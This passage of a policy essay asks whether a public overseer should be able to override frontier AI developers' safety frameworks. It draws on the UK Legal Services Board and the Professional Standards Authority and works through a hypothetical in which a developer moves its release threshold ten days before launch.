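The LSB can't correct a single bad disciplinary decision by the SRA. Oddly, the ban on interfering in individual cases does not appear in the section on intervention directions, which could let the LSB take over all of the SRA's disciplinary work in an extreme case. The LSB or its nominee would then presumably decide individual cases.

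### An overseer that can challenge single decisions

The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees ten regulators, which together register about two million health and social care workers. If a regulator's panel gives a short suspension to a nurse who stole drugs from patients, the PSA can ask a court to review the decision.

Section 29 of the *National Health Service Reform and Health Care Professions Act 2002* lets the PSA do this if it considers a decision "not sufficient" to protect the public. The PSA must consider people's health and safety, public confidence in the profession, and professional standards. It normally has 40 days from the end of the nurse's appeal period, or 56 days from the notice of the decision if the nurse has no right of appeal. The court can dismiss the case, quash the decision, replace it with one the panel could have made, or send the case back with instructions.

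The PSA takes decisions to court rather than making new ones itself. According to the Professional Standards Authority's *Section 29 Process and Guidelines* (2025), regulators report each decision within two working days. PSA staff close cases in which the panel imposed the most severe penalty and check the others for signs of leniency. Lawyers study the doubtful cases, and up to three trained decision-makers meet with an outside legal adviser to choose which to take to court.

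This process removes nearly all the cases. In 2025/26 the PSA received 2,213 decisions, reviewed 93 in detail and lodged 35 appeals, equal to less than 2% of the decisions received, according to its *Appealing fitness to practise decisions*. Of the 24 appeals that finished during the year, 21 succeeded or were settled, one failed and the PSA withdrew two, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/2026* (2026). That is a good result, but an overseer that appeals so rarely may be passing over some weaker cases that deserve an appeal.

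The PSA has strong powers over single cases, where the LSB has no say, but much less control than the LSB over rules. Under *Regulatory bodies and the Authority*, it can direct most of its regulators to make a rule, but only a rule that already needs approval from the Privy Council, the monarch's formal body of advisers, or from Northern Ireland's health department. For the UK-wide regulators, both Houses of Parliament must also approve an order before the direction takes effect. The government called this a "reserve power" in its notes to the *National Health Service Reform and Health Care Professions Act 2002*.

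An AI overseer could use the PSA's method by reviewing each decision to release an advanced model, allowing most of them and challenging the rare bad one in a court or specialist tribunal. Such releases are few enough that it could examine every one properly.

The Professional Standards Authority can appeal against decisions by panels, but it has had to argue that this power should also cover outcomes that a professional accepts without a hearing (see its *three things to get right for public protection*). A developer could use a similar gap by calling a new model a minor update that needs no formal decision. The overseer would need to be able to challenge that description as well as formal decisions.

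The PSA also acts only after a decision, which is too late if a model is about to go on sale.

### A threshold that moves ten days before a release

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model raises beginners' success rate on a set of laboratory tasks by 20 percentage points. The developer's new model raises the rate by 28 points. Ten days before the release, the developer changes the threshold to 35 points and announces that the model is below it.

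The developer may have a good reason, such as its scientists finding that the tasks were much easier than real weapons work. It may also want to avoid the two-month delay that the safeguards would cause.

Suppose too that the developer can change its framework without permission and an overseer has the LSB's power to give directions. The Legal Services Act sets minimum periods for the developer's replies but not for the advisers', so the timetable below allows one week for each round of advice. It also assumes that the overseer finds out about the change and acts on the same day.

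| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer raises the threshold, and the overseer sends a warning with a draft direction |
| 10 | The developer releases the model |
| 14 | The developer's first period for replying ends |
| 21 | A minister, the competition authority and a consumer panel have given advice |
| 28 | The country's most senior judge has given advice |
| 56 | The developer's second period for replying ends, and the overseer can give the direction |

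By then the model has been on sale for 46 days. Even this timetable is optimistic, because the LSB's directions to the SRA took about six months from the warning notice. The direction could restore the old threshold for future models, but it couldn't require the developer to withdraw this one.

A takeover would take even longer. *Intervention directions* (2022) gives the regulator 28 days to reply to the warning and another 28 to reply to the advice. If advisers again had two weeks, the overseer could take over on day 70.

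Requiring the overseer's prior approval for any change would work much better. The threshold would still be 20 on day 10, so the developer would have to add the safeguards or wait. A slow review would help keep the public safe, at least until day 28, when the overseer's silence would count as approval.

A determined developer could still release the model. The LSB can fine a regulator for disobeying a direction, but not just for acting on a change the LSB has not approved. The developer could also leave the threshold at 20 and decide that the true score was 19 because faults in the test had inflated the result. The overseer would then have no rule change to refuse.

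### What would have to change?

The LSB's powers would need at least four changes to deal with this case.

A developer should need prior approval only for changes that weaken its rules, so that it can tighten a threshold overnight. The LSB can already exempt some kinds of change from approval, and an AI overseer could exempt all changes that clearly make a rule stricter. If a developer asks to weaken an important safeguard and the overseer doesn't respond, the request should count as refused. An understaffed overseer could then block reasonable changes by doing nothing, so the developer should be able to ask a tribunal for a decision after, say, 60 days.

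Health regulators can use interim orders to restrict or suspend a professional while they investigate. The Scottish Law Commission explained in a joint report that most of these regulators could make such orders with immediate effect for up to 18 months, with a review at least every six months. A panel usually asks only whether an order is necessary to protect the public, and does not have to decide whether the allegations are true. The regulators' guidance reserves these orders for extreme cases.

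An AI overseer could have a similar power for a much shorter time, since a model may be out of date in 18 months. In the example, it could order a 30-day pause on day 1 and use it to find out why the threshold had changed. The pause would end automatically unless a tribunal extended it. The power would also cover the developer that reinterprets its test, because the order would apply to the release, not the framework's wording.

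The LSB's cap on fines is tied to a regulator's income from regulation, which an AI developer doesn't have. A developer's fine should instead depend on what it gains by breaking the rule. If a model brings in $50 million a week, releasing it six weeks early is worth $300 million, and a $10 million fine would take away little of that gain. A daily fine for ignoring a pause would have to exceed about $7 million. The FRONTIER Act's proposed $10 million a day would be enough in this case but might not be for a model that brings in more.

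An override requires someone able to make the decision in the developer's place. The LSB can nominate another body to take over a regulator's work, but an AI overseer might struggle to find one. Rival developers have the knowledge but also a conflict of interest, and independent testers such as METR are small and already busy. The overseer would therefore have to choose a panel in advance, arrange its access to the company's systems and give it some practice. The panel should take over as little as possible, because one that could only delay a release would need far fewer people than one that ran the developer's whole safety programme.

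### Enforced self-regulation

A developer could still write its own rules under this system. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite called a similar arrangement "enforced self-regulation". Each company writes rules to suit its business, and a public agency approves them or sends them back for improvement. The company's compliance staff then do most of the checking. They must tell the agency if managers overrule them, and the agency can punish breaches of the approved rules as breaches of the law.

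Today's safety frameworks have about half of this arrangement. Developers write the rules and employ people to check them, and California's law punishes some breaches, but no agency has to approve the rules first. The duty to report, which may be the most useful part, is also missing. With that duty in place, the overseer would learn at once if a chief executive moved the threshold against the safety officer's advice, without needing an inspector in the building. The duty would achieve little, however, where the chief executive and the safety officer make the decision together, as they do at Anthropic.

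Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and escalate only if that fails. They drew this as a pyramid, in which most cases end at the base with advice or a warning letter, and a few go on to fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence. Companies cooperate at the base because they believe the regulator will escalate to the top if it has to.

The LSB's powers range from mild to severe, but its threat to use the most severe is hard to believe because no other body could easily take over regulating solicitors. An AI overseer would have the same problem if it could only reprimand a leading developer or close it. A 30-day pause would be severe enough to matter, and a government might be willing to order one because it is milder than closure.

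A more basic difficulty with escalation is that it takes time. A regulator can begin gently with a factory that leaks a little pollution, see whether the leak stops and try something stronger next month. The overseer may get only one chance to act if a model could help someone start an epidemic. It should still begin with persuasion over late paperwork or unclear wording, but it needs the power to start by ordering a pause when the possible harm is catastrophic and hard to reverse.

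### The case for override

The most familiar argument for allowing an override is competition. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) warned that careful developers may slow down to keep their promises while less careful ones race ahead. Its examples include a clause in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without adequate ones. Ayobami thought that competing companies should never have that discretion, and proposed an independent statutory body that could set standards, impose fines and require a licence before release.

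Events since then mostly support the premise. In 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. However, its decision in November to delay a training run shows that a company can sometimes resist competitive pressure. OpenAI said it was taking a similar step, though, and a delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage when a rival is delaying too.

But an override might not help if it applied to only some developers. If an overseer could stop only one of five developers, customers would move to the other four, and the most careless might gain the most. The power therefore has to cover every developer that sells to the same customers, including foreign ones. Even then, it would not cover a developer that stayed out of the market and used its model privately in another country.

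The argument from harm to outsiders is stronger, because it would hold even if there were no race. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $400 million by releasing a model a month early, but doing so has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and an early release looks profitable. Its managers may be decent enough to refuse, but the public should not have to rely on that.

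Outsiders can benefit from a release as well. If the model would save hospitals and their patients $2 billion during that month, releasing it early might be right despite the risk. An overseer that took the blame for disasters but got no credit for useful products would tend to block too many releases, so the law should require it to weigh the benefits lost through delay.

A third argument is that a promise means little if the developer who made it can rewrite it. This is plainly true of present frameworks, and the example of the moving threshold is worrying even if the developer acted in good faith. But the argument doesn't justify all the powers its supporters sometimes want. Requiring the overseer's approval before any change would be enough to stop developers from loosening their rules at will. The power to stop a release or take over a decision has to be justified by the danger to outsiders.

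### The case against it

The overseer will usually know less about a model than the company that built it. Ayobami accepts this and expects regulators to rely heavily on developers' expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Test results are often reported without their margin of uncertainty, and a model can change between tests.

This is a good reason not to let officials write every test, but a weaker reason to deny them a veto. It takes less skill to see that a developer has not proved its case than to prove the opposite. METR didn't have to build a better model to notice that one employee had never answered the main question in Anthropic's survey. The PSA similarly judges whether a decision is good enough without holding the hearing again. In the example, anyone could ask why the threshold had moved ten days before the release,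 but the overseer would need a biologist to judge the answer.

Requiring prior approval could cause serious delays. The LSB took nine weeks over the SRA's consumer protection rules, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Five consecutive 90-day reviews would have taken 450 days. That would be unworkable, but prior approval becomes manageable if developers can clarify or tighten their rules freely and need permission only for a few important changes. The overseer should also let urgent security fixes take effect immediately, since delaying a fix for a known flaw would make people less safe.

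The most serious objection may be that a government could misuse the power for political ends, such as stopping a model because its answers embarrassed a minister or because its developer had backed a rival candidate. But governments already have some power to do this. In June 2026, for example, US export controls led Anthropic to disable two models. A law that required published reasons, a clear test and a quick appeal could make such interference harder.

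The PSA's design suggests two further protections. First, it can challenge a decision only for being too lenient, so a similar AI overseer could delay a release but never force one. Second, no single minister appoints its whole board. The Privy Council, the Scottish and Welsh ministers and Northern Ireland's health department each choose members. A country without several governments could divide the appointments among its legislature, courts and ministers. None of this would help if the people in charge did not want to use the power.

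Developers might also respond by promising less. If an overseer could hold them to their frameworks, their lawyers would prefer vague ones, as already happens under California's law. Developers might hesitate to try a strict new rule, because they would need permission to drop it. The overseer could address this by letting a developer adopt a stricter rule for six months, after which it would lapse unless renewed.

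Developers set different thresholds for danger, so they need a common minimum standard. Ayobami notes that Meta's framework required extra safeguards only when a model had every ability needed for a particular attack, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might require them when a model had only some of those abilities. One company could therefore consider a model too dangerous to release while another considered the same model acceptable. Ayobami proposes that regulators define the danger levels with concrete examples, such as a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher.

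American bank regulation offers a way to do this without taking over the companies' work. Before the 2008 crisis, banks chose the economic scenarios for their own stress tests. After it, Congress made the Federal Reserve supply the scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses. An AI overseer could similarly set the threshold and let developers propose the test. The developer in the example could not then have moved the threshold, though it could still have chosen an easy test.

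The last objection is that override makes the state responsible. If the overseer lets a model through and people die, the developer will say that the government approved it. A law can reduce this problem by stating that the developer remains liable and that the absence of an objection is not approval. That is believable when the overseer only refuses a weaker rule or orders a short pause, because the developer still decides whether its model is safe, but much less so after a takeover, when the overseer's own panel has made the decision. A government should therefore take over only when a developer has defied its orders or can no longer make a competent decision, and it should expect to share the blame if its panel decides wrongly.
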